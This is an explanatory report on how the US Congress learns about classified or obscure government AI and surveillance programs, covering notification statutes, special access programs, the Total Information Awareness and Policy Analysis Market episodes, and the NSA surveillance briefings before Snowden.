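# How legislatures discover classified or obscure government AI programs

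## What must a government tell its legislature about secret programs?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for surveillance, intelligence analysis and warfare, and legislatures approve the funding. Legislators often know little about what that money buys. Some programs are secret, and others are public but appear only in budget tables and contract notices that hardly anyone in a legislature reads. How legislators find out depends partly on what the law requires the executive to tell them. In the United States, public statutes set out those requirements.

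A classified program is a government activity whose existence or details may legally be disclosed only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. An obscure program is not secret, but few legislators notice it because its public traces are scattered, technical or misleadingly named. Many programs combine the two, with a public name and secret contents. A member of Congress who suspects an obscure program exists can ask a staffer to look for it, phone the agency, or read the budget line aloud in a hearing. If the program is classified, the member may lack permission to see the file or, having seen it, to discuss it with colleagues. The notification statutes cover intelligence work and specially protected defense programs, so an unclassified AI contract at an ordinary agency triggers none of them, however large it is.

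### Committees and clearances

For most of the Cold War, Congress asked the intelligence agencies for very little information. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of the agency's operations abroad. Stennis, a leading overseer of the agency, cut him off: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" The political scientist Loch Johnson (2003) recounts this exchange in *Governing in the Absence of Angels* and traces the closer oversight that followed to New York Times articles of late 1974 about CIA spying inside the United States. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House followed with its own committee a year later.

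These two intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies. The Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, answers mainly to four "defense committees", the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each house. The Armed Services committees authorize programs by writing the yearly law that permits them and sets ceilings on them. The Appropriations committees provide the money. The intelligence committees also authorize programs, and both houses reserve seats on them for members of the defense committees, according to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. The foreign affairs, judiciary and homeland security committees also oversee some intelligence work, according to the Service's *Congressional Oversight of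 Intelligence*.

Some activities escape oversight because so many committees share responsibility for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes "occasional confusion" over whether the intelligence or the defense committees have jurisdiction. A 2009 House report criticized the Department of Defense for calling clandestine intelligence gathering "preparation of the environment" when it had only the slightest link to a future operation. As a result, the intelligence committees often did not see the activity, and the defense committees had no reason to look outside their own field. An AI system that serves both a spy agency and a military command could escape oversight in the same way.

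Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, call funding the strongest lever Congress has over the agencies. But they found that the appropriators, who wrote the budgets, mostly did not see the classified detail that the authorizing committees saw. They add that intelligence officials much preferred dealing with the appropriators.

Elected members need no security clearance because their office gives them access, but in practice they see mainly what their own committees receive. Staff do need a clearance. For the most tightly held defense programs, both members and staff must also go through a "program access request". In September 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks dropped a five-question screening form from that procedure for members of both houses and for professional staff of the defense and oversight committees, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon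 Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021).

### Intelligence activities and covert action

Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (50 U.S.C. 3091), the President must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still in preparation. The President must also report illegal activities promptly. But an activity may begin without the committees' approval.

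The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (section 3092) requires the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. Reports on significant planned activities or significant failures must be in writing, state the facts concisely and explain why they matter. The committees may request further material, including the legal basis for an activity. These duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives agencies some room to withhold information.

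What agencies must report depends largely on what counts as "significant". Under a 2017 directive summarized by the Congressional Research Service, each agency decides which of its activities are reportable and then generally has 14 days to notify the committees. The directive's examples include operations that risk lives and new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. An AI system that gathers a new kind of data would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a system that sorts data the agency already holds would.

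Covert action, which means activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role, has stricter rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093), the President must approve each action in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the written finding may follow within 48 hours, but no finding may approve an action that has already happened. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and state whether outside parties will take part. The committees normally receive it before the action starts. They must also be told about significant later changes, such as expanded authority or significant spending.

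In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the President may restrict the finding to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight: the party leaders of both houses, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The President must give them written reasons for the restriction, and within 180 days must either open the finding to both full committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons. Since each new statement starts another 180 days, a restriction can last indefinitely. The remaining committee members must be told that a restricted notice exists and given a "general description" of it. The statute also provides for cases in which nobody in Congress is told beforehand. The President must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion", but the statute doesn't set a number of days.

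The 180-day review and the general description come from a 2010 compromise. In 2009, the House intelligence committee had voted to let the committees, rather than the President, decide when to restrict a briefing. The executive branch responded that the President's advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee's version kept the Gang of Eight, and the House eventually accepted it (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

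Most AI programs would never need a finding. The definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so software for surveillance or targeting would usually fall outside it. The statute provides for Gang of Eight briefings only on covert action, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the executive also uses them for other very sensitive intelligence activities. It sometimes briefs only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, a "Gang of Four" that appears in no statute. Observers have described such briefings as oral and often cursory, with one or two senior staff present.

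The military usually tells legislators about an operation after it happens. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation, and reports to them every quarter on cyber capabilities developed as weapons. An AI tool built for hacking would presumably belong in that quarterly report.

### Special access programs

A special access program limits access more tightly than its classification level normally requires. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, describes how these programs differ in sensitivity. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" program is secret, as it once was for Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project. "Waived" programs are the most sensitive, and few people in Congress hear about them.

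Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Defense may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The section also provides for two annual reports. The first, due on February 1, covers new programs. It gives the justification for each program's special status and its estimated total cost, and lists any existing programs with a similar technology or mission. The second, due on March 1, gives the total requested for all special access programs. For each program, it also gives a brief description, the major milestones, the actual cost in every past year, and cost estimates running four years beyond the budget year.

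It is unclear how much of this Congress still receives. According to a note printed with the section in August 2025, a 2016 law ended the requirement to submit both annual reports, effective December 31, 2021. The Department may still send them in some form, and the note does not cover the 30-day notice, which is a separate requirement. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, which covers secret defense programs protected by measures short of special access status, requires similar annual reports and a similar 30-day wait. A clause added to it in December 2021 goes further, forbidding the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction, including special access programs.

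A legislature may learn little about a secret program even from a full report. A 2013 Department of Defense instruction, since replaced, had the annual report list programs by unclassified nicknames. The Federation of American Scientists noted that one program may also contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects. A committee could therefore know a program's nickname and total cost without knowing that one project inside it trains an AI model.

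Waivers narrow the audience further. The Secretary of Defense may decide, case by case, that including some information in a report would harm national security. The Secretary then gives that information, with the justification, only to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defense committees. These eight people are not the Gang of Eight. On a close reading, the waiver covers the contents of reports but not the 30-day notice, so the full committees should still hear that a program is about to begin. The Federation of American Scientists interprets the waiver more broadly, so that only the eight may learn of a waived program. The law is clearer for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Under the U.S. Code, the agency's Administrator may also waive the notice and the waiting period, and inform only the same eight committee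 leaders.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Notices are useful only if somebody reads them and asks about them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress watches agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations of its intent. It reads documents, commissions studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and complain about them, and it responds when they do.

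Legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. As Magazinnik summarizes the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, outsiders do the watching, so members can spend their time on matters that voters care about and take credit for fixing them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seems to neglect its agencies may in fact control them quite well.

The argument depends on outsiders who can see what an agency does, and few can see secret programs. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told Grossman and Simon that "intelligence is a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who follow nearly everything else the government does. He contrasted it with the problems at the Walter Reed military hospital, which Washington Post reporters exposed. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, compares the intelligence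 committees with the rest of Congress in much the same way. An obscure program is easier to oversee because any outsider may examine it, provided that someone understands what they are looking at.

Patrols have problems too, partly because members win few votes with work that nobody can see. Former Senator Mike DeWine said that intelligence officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions", which is difficult for a member who has never heard of the program. The political scientist Amy Zegart puts much of the blame on Congress's own limited expertise and weak budgetary power over the agencies. The lack of expertise probably hurts more than usual with a subject as technical as AI.

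Officials can also deny a secret program when legislators ask about it directly. In the 1980s, staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy office, ran a secret organization to support rebels in Nicaragua after Congress moved to curb such operations. They denied its existence in person to the leaders of the intelligence committees. A Middle Eastern newspaper broke the story in 1986, Johnson writes.

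How often each kind of oversight works is uncertain. Johnson cites data published in 1990 by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, which showed that patrols had become more common than responses to alarms, though only in domestic policy. Bellodi notes in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* that evidence is still limited on who raises alarms and which alarms lead Congress to act.

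### What counts as finding out

"Congress knew" can mean several things. In a second 2018 report on covert action, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress assess an activity's premises, impact, viability, funding and unintended consequences. For AI programs, four kinds of knowledge cover most of these points: that the program exists; its scale in money, people, data and computing power; its purpose; and its effects, including errors and harm. A legislature can have any one of these without the next, and the notification duties provide some more fully than others.

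| Notice | Existence | Scale | Purpose | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity | If the agency judges it significant | No set content | Explanation of its significance | Significant failures; illegal acts |
| Covert action | Normally before it starts | Agencies and outside parties involved; significant spending changes | Foreign policy objective | Significant failures |
| Special access program | 30 days before it starts | Yearly costs, in a report no longer mandatory under section 119 | Brief description, in the same report | Milestones only |
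| Waived special access program | Certain only for eight committee leaders | Eight leaders only | Eight leaders only | Eight leaders only |

Legislatures learn least about a program's effects from required reports. An agency must report a significant failure, but none of these duties requires it to state how often a system errs or whom the errors hurt.

Oversight also depends on how many members know about a program and what they are free to do about it. Members who receive a secret notice can question officials in closed session or write to the President. According to Grossman and Simon, Peter Hoekstra, then chair of the House intelligence committee, wrote to the President in May 2006 to protest about programs the administration had not disclosed, and got a meeting with the CIA director. But members of the intelligence committees may not publicly discuss even unclassified committee information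 without the committee's approval, and members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own.

Congress's strongest response to a secret program is to cut off its money. Under section 3094 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency may not spend funds on an activity for which Congress has denied them. Denying funds takes votes, first in a committee and then in both chambers, and eight members who may not explain their reasons to colleagues will struggle to win them. The executive can therefore meet its duty of notice while nearly everyone who would have to vote against the program remains unaware of it. Discovery gives a legislature control only when enough members know enough to win that vote.

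## How did Congress find out about Total Information Awareness and the Policy Analysis Market?

In September 2003 Congress voted to cut off money for Total Information Awareness (TIA), a research program that aimed to find terrorists by searching enormous collections of data, and to close the office that ran it. Two months earlier, two senators had stopped a much smaller project from the same office, the Policy Analysis Market, within about a day. Neither project was secret. TIA had been in the public budget since early 2002 and its director had briefed committee staff, but most members of Congress took an interest only after newspapers covered it. Parts of TIA continued after the vote under new names in the classified intelligence budget, and a reporter published those names in 2006.

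### What TIA was for

In January 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Department of Defense, created an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the secret operation to support rebels in Nicaragua, and an appeals court had overturned his resulting felony convictions. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*, Poindexter pitched Total Information Awareness (TIA) to DARPA in October 2001 as "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism". He originally wanted to classify the program, but that plan changed, which helped attract outside ideas and left TIA obscure rather than classified.

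TIA was meant to detect terrorist plans from the records that people leave behind. A terrorist group has to apply for visas, rent cars, buy plane tickets and move money, and the combination may be suspicious even though each step is ordinary. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gives the September 11, 2001 attacks as the motivating example. The hijackers had taken flight lessons, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received foreign deposits. TIA's software would look for suspicious combinations across many databases and only then identify the people involved. Analysts would supply some of the patterns by imagining an attack and working backwards to the steps it required.

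Other teams in Poindexter's office worked on translating foreign speech and text, recognizing people at a distance, and predicting what particular terrorist groups would do. DARPA hoped to combine all this in a prototype within three to five years. If it worked, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would take it over.

Most of the databases belonged to private companies, and most of the people in them had nothing to do with terrorism. Accuracy was also a concern, because terrorists are so rare that even a very good search would produce mostly false leads. If a system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag 200,000 innocent people in a population of 200 million. DARPA answered that TIA would check each suspect several times, using different methods. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, set out the dispute over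 false leads for Congress and is also the best guide to what Congress had already heard about TIA.

### A public program that few members noticed

DARPA asked for TIA money in its public budget papers for fiscal year 2003, which ran from October 2002 to September 2003. On February 26, 2002, weeks after his office opened, Poindexter briefed staff of the committees that authorize defense programs. In May the two Armed Services committees reported on the fiscal 2003 defense bill. The House committee praised DARPA's information awareness work and recommended no cuts to the part of the budget that held most of it. The Senate committee wanted to cut both Genisys, a project to combine and search large databases, and a project on early detection of biological attacks. The House and Senate negotiators who later settled the appropriations bill mentioned only Genisys, and thought its delays might justify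 less money.

Committees of both houses had commented on parts of TIA six months before the public debate began, but probably few members looked at the whole program. Congress funds DARPA's research through one large account, so neither the final conference reports on the two defense bills nor the statutes mentioned the TIA system, and members funded it without voting on it separately.

Poindexter described TIA at a DARPA conference in August 2002, and technology reporters wrote about it. National newspapers began covering it late that year. On November 14 the columnist William Safire published "You Are a Suspect" in The New York Times. Safire listed credit card purchases, prescriptions, e-mails, school grades and much else, and wrote that all of it would go into a government database, "the supersnoop's dream". Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security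 Agency* reprints the passage.

Safire exaggerated when he wrote that the system was a few weeks away. DARPA was years from a prototype and was testing its tools on existing intelligence data and invented records. But the most alarming phrase in his column, a "virtual, centralized grand database", came from the Department of Defense. In *Office of Total Information Awareness*, Wyden (2003) read almost the same words to the Senate from the program's website.

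The column worked as a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it could do so because TIA was unclassified and outsiders were free to check the facts. For example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, calculated the program's cost itself.

### Ten million dollars or 317 million

The privacy group calculated a cost of $112 million for fiscal 2003 and $240 million over three years. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of defense responsible for DARPA, told reporters on November 20, 2002 that the 2003 cost was $10 million. Belasco found that the published figures differed because people were counting different things.

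| Amount | Fiscal years | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $10.0 million | 2003 | Joining the parts into one prototype, the only item labeled TIA |
| $110.6 million | 2003 | The eight efforts that DARPA's budget papers tied to TIA, including the joining |
| $137.5 million | 2003 | All 16 efforts in Poindexter's office |
| $317.0 million | 2001–2003 | The same 16 efforts over three years |

The layout of the defense budget made the confusion easy. The budget lists research in numbered units called program elements, each of which may contain several projects. The item labeled "Total Information Awareness System" was in a project on command and control systems. A staffer who searched the budget for TIA by name would have found only that item, which was for $10 million. Most of the technology TIA would use was in a different program element, under project titles such as "Asymmetric Threat" and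 "Intelligent Systems and Software". By Belasco's figures, that element contained about $102 million of the office's work for 2003, compared with $35.5 million in the element with the TIA item.

Aldridge's figure was correct for that one item but understated the program's scale. In January 2003 DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told congressional staff that all the money in Poindexter's office counted as TIA, which made the program almost fourteen times larger. The $317 million total overstates the price of a new surveillance system, because it covers three years and includes translation and decision-support research that began in 1996 and 1997. The most useful number for a legislator deciding the 2003 budget was probably $137.5 million, which Belasco calculated from a DARPA list of projects.

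### The Wyden amendment and Grassley's audit

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the Department's inspector general in November 2002 to ask whether controls would limit TIA to foreign intelligence and keep it from being used on Americans, as he told the Senate in *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (Grassley, 2003). An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Grassley also asked the Attorney General what part the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had in the program. He requested an answer by February 10, 2003, but had not received one by mid-March.

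Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, used the budget. In January 2003 he complained that TIA was "going forward without congressional oversight". That was too strong, given the staff briefing and the committee reports of the previous spring. But he also said that nobody had told senators what safeguards would apply, and those reports, as Belasco describes them, did not address safeguards.

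Congress enacted Wyden's amendment in February 2003 as part of a large spending bill. Research money for TIA would stop unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence sent Congress a joint report within 90 days. The President could prevent the cutoff only by certifying that the report was not practicable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The three officials had to explain the spending and schedule for every TIA project, including target dates for deployment. They also had to assess whether such a system would predict terrorist acts and how it would affect privacy. The standing notification duties require much less information about a program's effects.

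The amendment also barred any agency from deploying TIA technology, or transferring it to another agency, until the Secretary of Defense had notified Congress and Congress had specifically authorized and funded the deployment or transfer. It exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work against people who were not "U.S. persons". The Senate adopted the amendment unanimously. In May, Wyden warned colleagues in *Intelligence Authorization* (2003) that he would object to taking up any bill that weakened the amendment.

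Grassley's audit ran from January to October 2003. Senators Chuck Hagel and Bill Nelson had raised similar concerns. The Department of Defense Inspector General published the results as *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) on December 12, ten weeks after Congress had ended most of the funding. The auditors found that DARPA had developed TIA without assessing its effect on privacy and had left the Department's own privacy, policy and legal experts out of the experiments. The under secretary's office had at first supervised the program only lightly.

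The auditors did not conclude that anyone had violated privacy rules. The law did not require a privacy assessment, because DARPA was using intelligence data and invented records, but the auditors thought one prudent for a system that police might eventually use. DARPA's director objected that the agency was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors replied that Aldridge had told the press TIA would go to law enforcement agencies, among others, if it proved useful. The Department agreed to assess privacy before anyone used such tools operationally, and to appoint a privacy ombudsman for such technology. By then DARPA no longer had a TIA program. The auditors had also printed the titles of the TIA contracts, which proved useful in a way Grassley could not have planned.

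### From an appendix to a press conference

The report required by Wyden's amendment reached Congress on time. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), dated May 20, changed "Total" in TIA's name to "Terrorism". It put the cost at $53.8 million over three years, again counting only the work of joining the parts. Two pages of an appendix on programs "of secondary interest" covered Futures Markets Applied to Prediction, or FutureMAP.

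FutureMAP was research on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the event at roughly 30%. Anyone who knows something relevant can profit by trading on it, so the price should combine information scattered among many people. DARPA's example question was whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year.

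DARPA was already supporting two trials. In one, 15 to 20 invited participants would answer specific questions for the Department. The other was a long-running market in which "a wide range of participants" would trade on things like a country's economic output and civil unrest. This was apparently the Policy Analysis Market, though DARPA did not use the name in this entry. The funding table listed no money for 2002 and 2003, then requests for $3 million and $5 million, but according to Wyden, DARPA had already spent about $600,000 on the market. DARPA did write that a small-business research program was supporting the trials, but gave no amount.

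Wyden wrote to ask for more details, including about this program, and got no answer. This was probably the June 24 letter that he later showed to reporters. He and Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat on the Defense Appropriations Subcommittee, were running their own small project on government waste, and they spent a couple of weeks going through DARPA's website. On the morning of July 28, 2003, they told reporters what they had found (transcript in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003).

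The website offered sample contracts on whether someone would assassinate the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, whether the king of Jordan would be overthrown and whether North Korea would launch a missile attack. Registration was to open in a few days and trading was to begin on October 1, with up to 10,000 traders by January. Wyden complained that the site hid this behind phrases such as "using market-based techniques for avoiding surprise". DARPA had used nearly the same phrase in its report to Congress in May.

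The senators told DARPA to stop. If it refused, they would try to remove the money during negotiations over the next defense appropriations bill. Only the Senate's version of that bill would have ended TIA.

### Who revealed the market?

Dorgan said the day after the press conference that DARPA's page was gone a couple of hours after it ended. ABC's evening news covered the market on the night of the press conference, and The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and others covered it in their July 29 editions. By 11:26 that morning in Washington, Dow Jones was reporting that the Department would abandon the plan, citing the chairman of a Senate committee. Within the hour, Reuters reported the same, citing Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense. These times come from *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a list of articles and broadcasts.

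Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*, told the Senate on July 28 that the press conference had taken place "this morning", and the first New York Times article on the list appeared a day later. These dates rule out some later accounts that credit the Times with the discovery, such as Government Executive's 2006 statement that the paper "revealed" the market.

The press had covered the market before the senators drew attention to it. A companion list, *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, includes a television interview from March 14, 2003, and two articles from March 17, one on the front page of an edition of the Chicago Tribune and the other in a securities trade paper. Congress seems not to have reacted to this coverage.

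Dorgan told reporters on July 29 that neither he nor Wyden had known about the program, according to Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003). But Wyden must have known for the previous few weeks, since he had asked DARPA about it in writing. Republican senators told the Associated Press that they had had few clues. Congress had received the May report ten weeks earlier, so members could have read about the market's purpose and requested budget. Hardly anyone seems to have read that far, and anyone who did would not have learned the market's name or opening date.

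Wyden also wondered whether opening the market would have violated his amendment, which forbade deployment without approval from Congress. He thought that DARPA might have escaped the ban because a private contractor was going to run the market. The cancellation left that question unanswered. Dorgan asked more broadly, "What additional programs are there that we don't yet know about?"

### Did the senators describe it correctly?

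The market's defenders thought the senators had killed something they did not understand. In *Best Guess*, Klarreich (2003) gave Syria's economic output and political instability in Iran as examples of what people would have traded. These examples are much closer to DARPA's description in May than to a "betting parlor" on atrocities. She added that the developers blundered by using the website to invite participants to suggest more topics. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) pointed out that similar markets had forecast elections and other events for years, generally with excellent records. A writer for Reason accused Wyden of ignoring what intelligence agencies might learn from the prices while traders won and lost money.

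The assassination contract did appear on a Department of Defense website, and the senators told reporters that they were relying on the site alone and did not know all the details. Wyden's fear that anyone could trade was consistent with DARPA's own report, which described a "wide range of participants." He also worried that terrorists might trade anonymously, either to profit from their plans or to mislead the government. DARPA's theory partly addresses this worry, since a trade based on inside knowledge would move the price and so give a warning, but it doesn't help much against someone who is willing to lose money to mislead.

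Robin Hanson, an economist who helped create the market, later tried to measure who had been right. He rated the impression that 396 articles gave of the project and compared it with six signs that an article was well informed, such as its length, how long after the outcry it appeared and whether it mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge. The blog post *terrorism futures* reproduces his summary. Hanson concluded that the better-informed press favored the market, which matched the impression of a writer at Econlib (2005) that the earliest daily coverage had been the most scornful. But Hanson was judging criticism of his own project, and reporters who spoke to insiders would naturally pick up their view. The study is therefore weak evidence that the market was a good idea, though it is better evidence that the first day's coverage, on which the Department acted, was among the least informed.

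Nobody in Congress tested either side's claims before the decision. The Department dropped the market about a day after the press conference, without a hearing.

### The termination and the classified exception

Poindexter resigned in August. Wyden said the betting scheme had given him more reason to go after the rest of TIA, and in late September House and Senate negotiators agreed to end it. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that they ordered the Information Awareness Office closed "immediately". Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* quoted Wyden as saying, "The lights are out." The Senate passed the bill 95 to 0 on September 25.

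In August 2003, TIA's experimental network already had 320 users at agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Investigators at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp had used TIA tools to look for links between detainees in hundreds of interrogation reports. Government Executive published most of these details in 2006. Congress had received a hint in March 2003, in a single sentence about Guantánamo in Belasco's report.

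Section 8131 of the defense appropriations act banned TIA, its components and "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government. But it made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which the intelligence budget would pay for. A classified annex, the secret part of a bill's papers that cleared members and staff may read, described these tools. Agencies could use them only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Several projects that Congress considered harmless, such as speech recognition and wargaming, stayed at DARPA.

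Anyone who read the act could therefore see that something had survived, but not what it was. On the day of the vote, Senator Daniel Inouye told the Senate that the negotiators "have agreed to allow this effort to continue" and that the classified programs had safeguards for citizens. Wyden also knew about the exception, and told Government Executive that it meant law-abiding Americans would not be spied on at home. It is unknown how many of the 95 senators understood that the annex covered the core of TIA.

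Secrecy News pointed out that same week that a similar program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, was still running. It belonged to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a little-known research office at NSA headquarters. The program had awarded $64 million in contracts in September 2002, and at least six TIA contractors also worked on it. Jim McGee, a specialist reporter at CQ Homeland Security, had written about it twice. The program had no figure like Poindexter to attract attention, and it continued quietly while Congress dismantled TIA.

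In October, Senator Saxby Chambliss promised a Washington audience that Congress would not let intelligence agencies gather information on people's personal lives. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, admitted that "none of us really have the answer" about how to enforce such a promise, according to *Keeping the Sons of "TIA" in Check* (2003).

### Basketball and Topsail

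People in the field generally knew that parts of TIA had survived, but nobody would tell Shane Harris, a reporter who had followed the program for years, which parts or where they were, because that information was classified. He found out after obtaining documents, and published his findings in National Journal (2006) on February 23.

Two important parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity. One was the core prototype system, which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had been building under a $19 million contract. After the vote in Congress, an executive at the firm told subcontractors by e-mail that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work "Basketball". Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. The other part was Genoa II, software to help teams of analysts anticipate attacks, which became "Topsail".

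The e-mails supplied the name Basketball, and intelligence sources confirmed the move and the renaming of Genoa II as Topsail. Harris then used public documents to match the new names to the old projects. A Department of Defense list of agreements for fiscal 2004 showed that Basketball was funded until at least September 2004. The list described it as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" for warning of threats and making decisions, and the full description was identical to the one in the 2002 contract for the TIA prototype. In December 2003, the Department of Defense Inspector General had published the same words among the titles of TIA's contracts. Harris also found a government press release about a $3.7 million Topsail contract from October 2005, which repeated the old descriptions of Genoa II almost word for word.

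A congressional aide could have used public documents to match Basketball to the earlier project, but only after learning the new name or thinking to search for the old phrase. The match was possible because the officials and contractors who renamed the projects had not rewritten the descriptions. If they had been more careful and done so, Harris would have had only his e-mails and sources.

The National Research Council later judged that Congress had driven this kind of data mining out of public view, freed it from legal restrictions and stopped research on protecting privacy. The Council relied on Harris for its account of the transfer, so that account does not independently confirm his reporting. The Council also overstated the loss of legal restrictions, since section 8131 still limited how agencies could use the surviving tools. Its claim about privacy research is better supported. Government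 Executive reported that the new sponsor had dropped a multimillion-dollar effort on privacy protection and plans for permanent records that would have shown who misused the system.

Some members of Congress must have known about the transfer from the start, because the negotiators of September 2003 had approved the classified annex. Inouye spoke for them in public. Dorgan had expected to be one of the negotiators, but it isn't public whether he read the annex. At an open hearing of the intelligence committee in February 2006, about three weeks before Harris's article, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies, and mentioned press reports that they had. He may not have known about the transfer, or he may have known and wanted an answer on the public record.

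John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, both said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the projects arrived there, asked to answer in closed session. Harris told Democracy Now! that he presumed the answer was yes.

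## What did Congress know about NSA surveillance before Snowden?

When the NSA took over the core of TIA in late 2003, it had already been running a larger secret program for two years. A handful of congressional leaders knew about that program, and most other members learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005. In June 2013 newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, to reveal that the agency was also collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. More members already knew about this collection. The intelligence committees had followed it for years, and officials had written a classified description for every member to read, although many House members never got the chance.

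### Four members in October 2001

Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has required the government to get an order from a special court that meets in secret before most intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and e-mails entering or leaving the country without such an order if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The authorization also covered activities that officials kept secret for longer, including bulk collection of records of Americans' calls and e-mails. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days. Much of what the public knows about the program comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the inspectors general of five agencies wrote together.

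On October 25, 2001, White House officials and Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, briefed the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee on the agency's surveillance program: Porter Goss, Nancy Pelosi, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. By the NSA's count, it gave 17 briefings to members of Congress and their staff before the press reported on the program in December 2005. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress ever suggested stopping it.

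The members' silence is weak evidence that they approved, because they had almost nobody to consult. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had become the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat that year, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it, while secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel. The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness (TIA). He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it only after The New York Times published its story about the program.

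Legal advice was scarce inside the executive branch too. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early opinions defending the program, and even his supervisor didn't know about the program. Yoo's successors concluded that he had described some of the activities inaccurately. He had also left out a section of the 1978 act that lets the government wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress meant to limit wartime surveillance.

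### The White House meeting of March 2004

By early March 2004, the Justice Department's new lawyers believed parts of the program were illegal. James Comey, standing in for the hospitalized Attorney General, refused to approve its renewal. On March 10, a day before the authorization expired, the White House called in the full Gang of Eight, the congressional party and intelligence committee leaders. Emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), a post on a blog that follows surveillance law, describes this as the first time all eight had heard about the program together.

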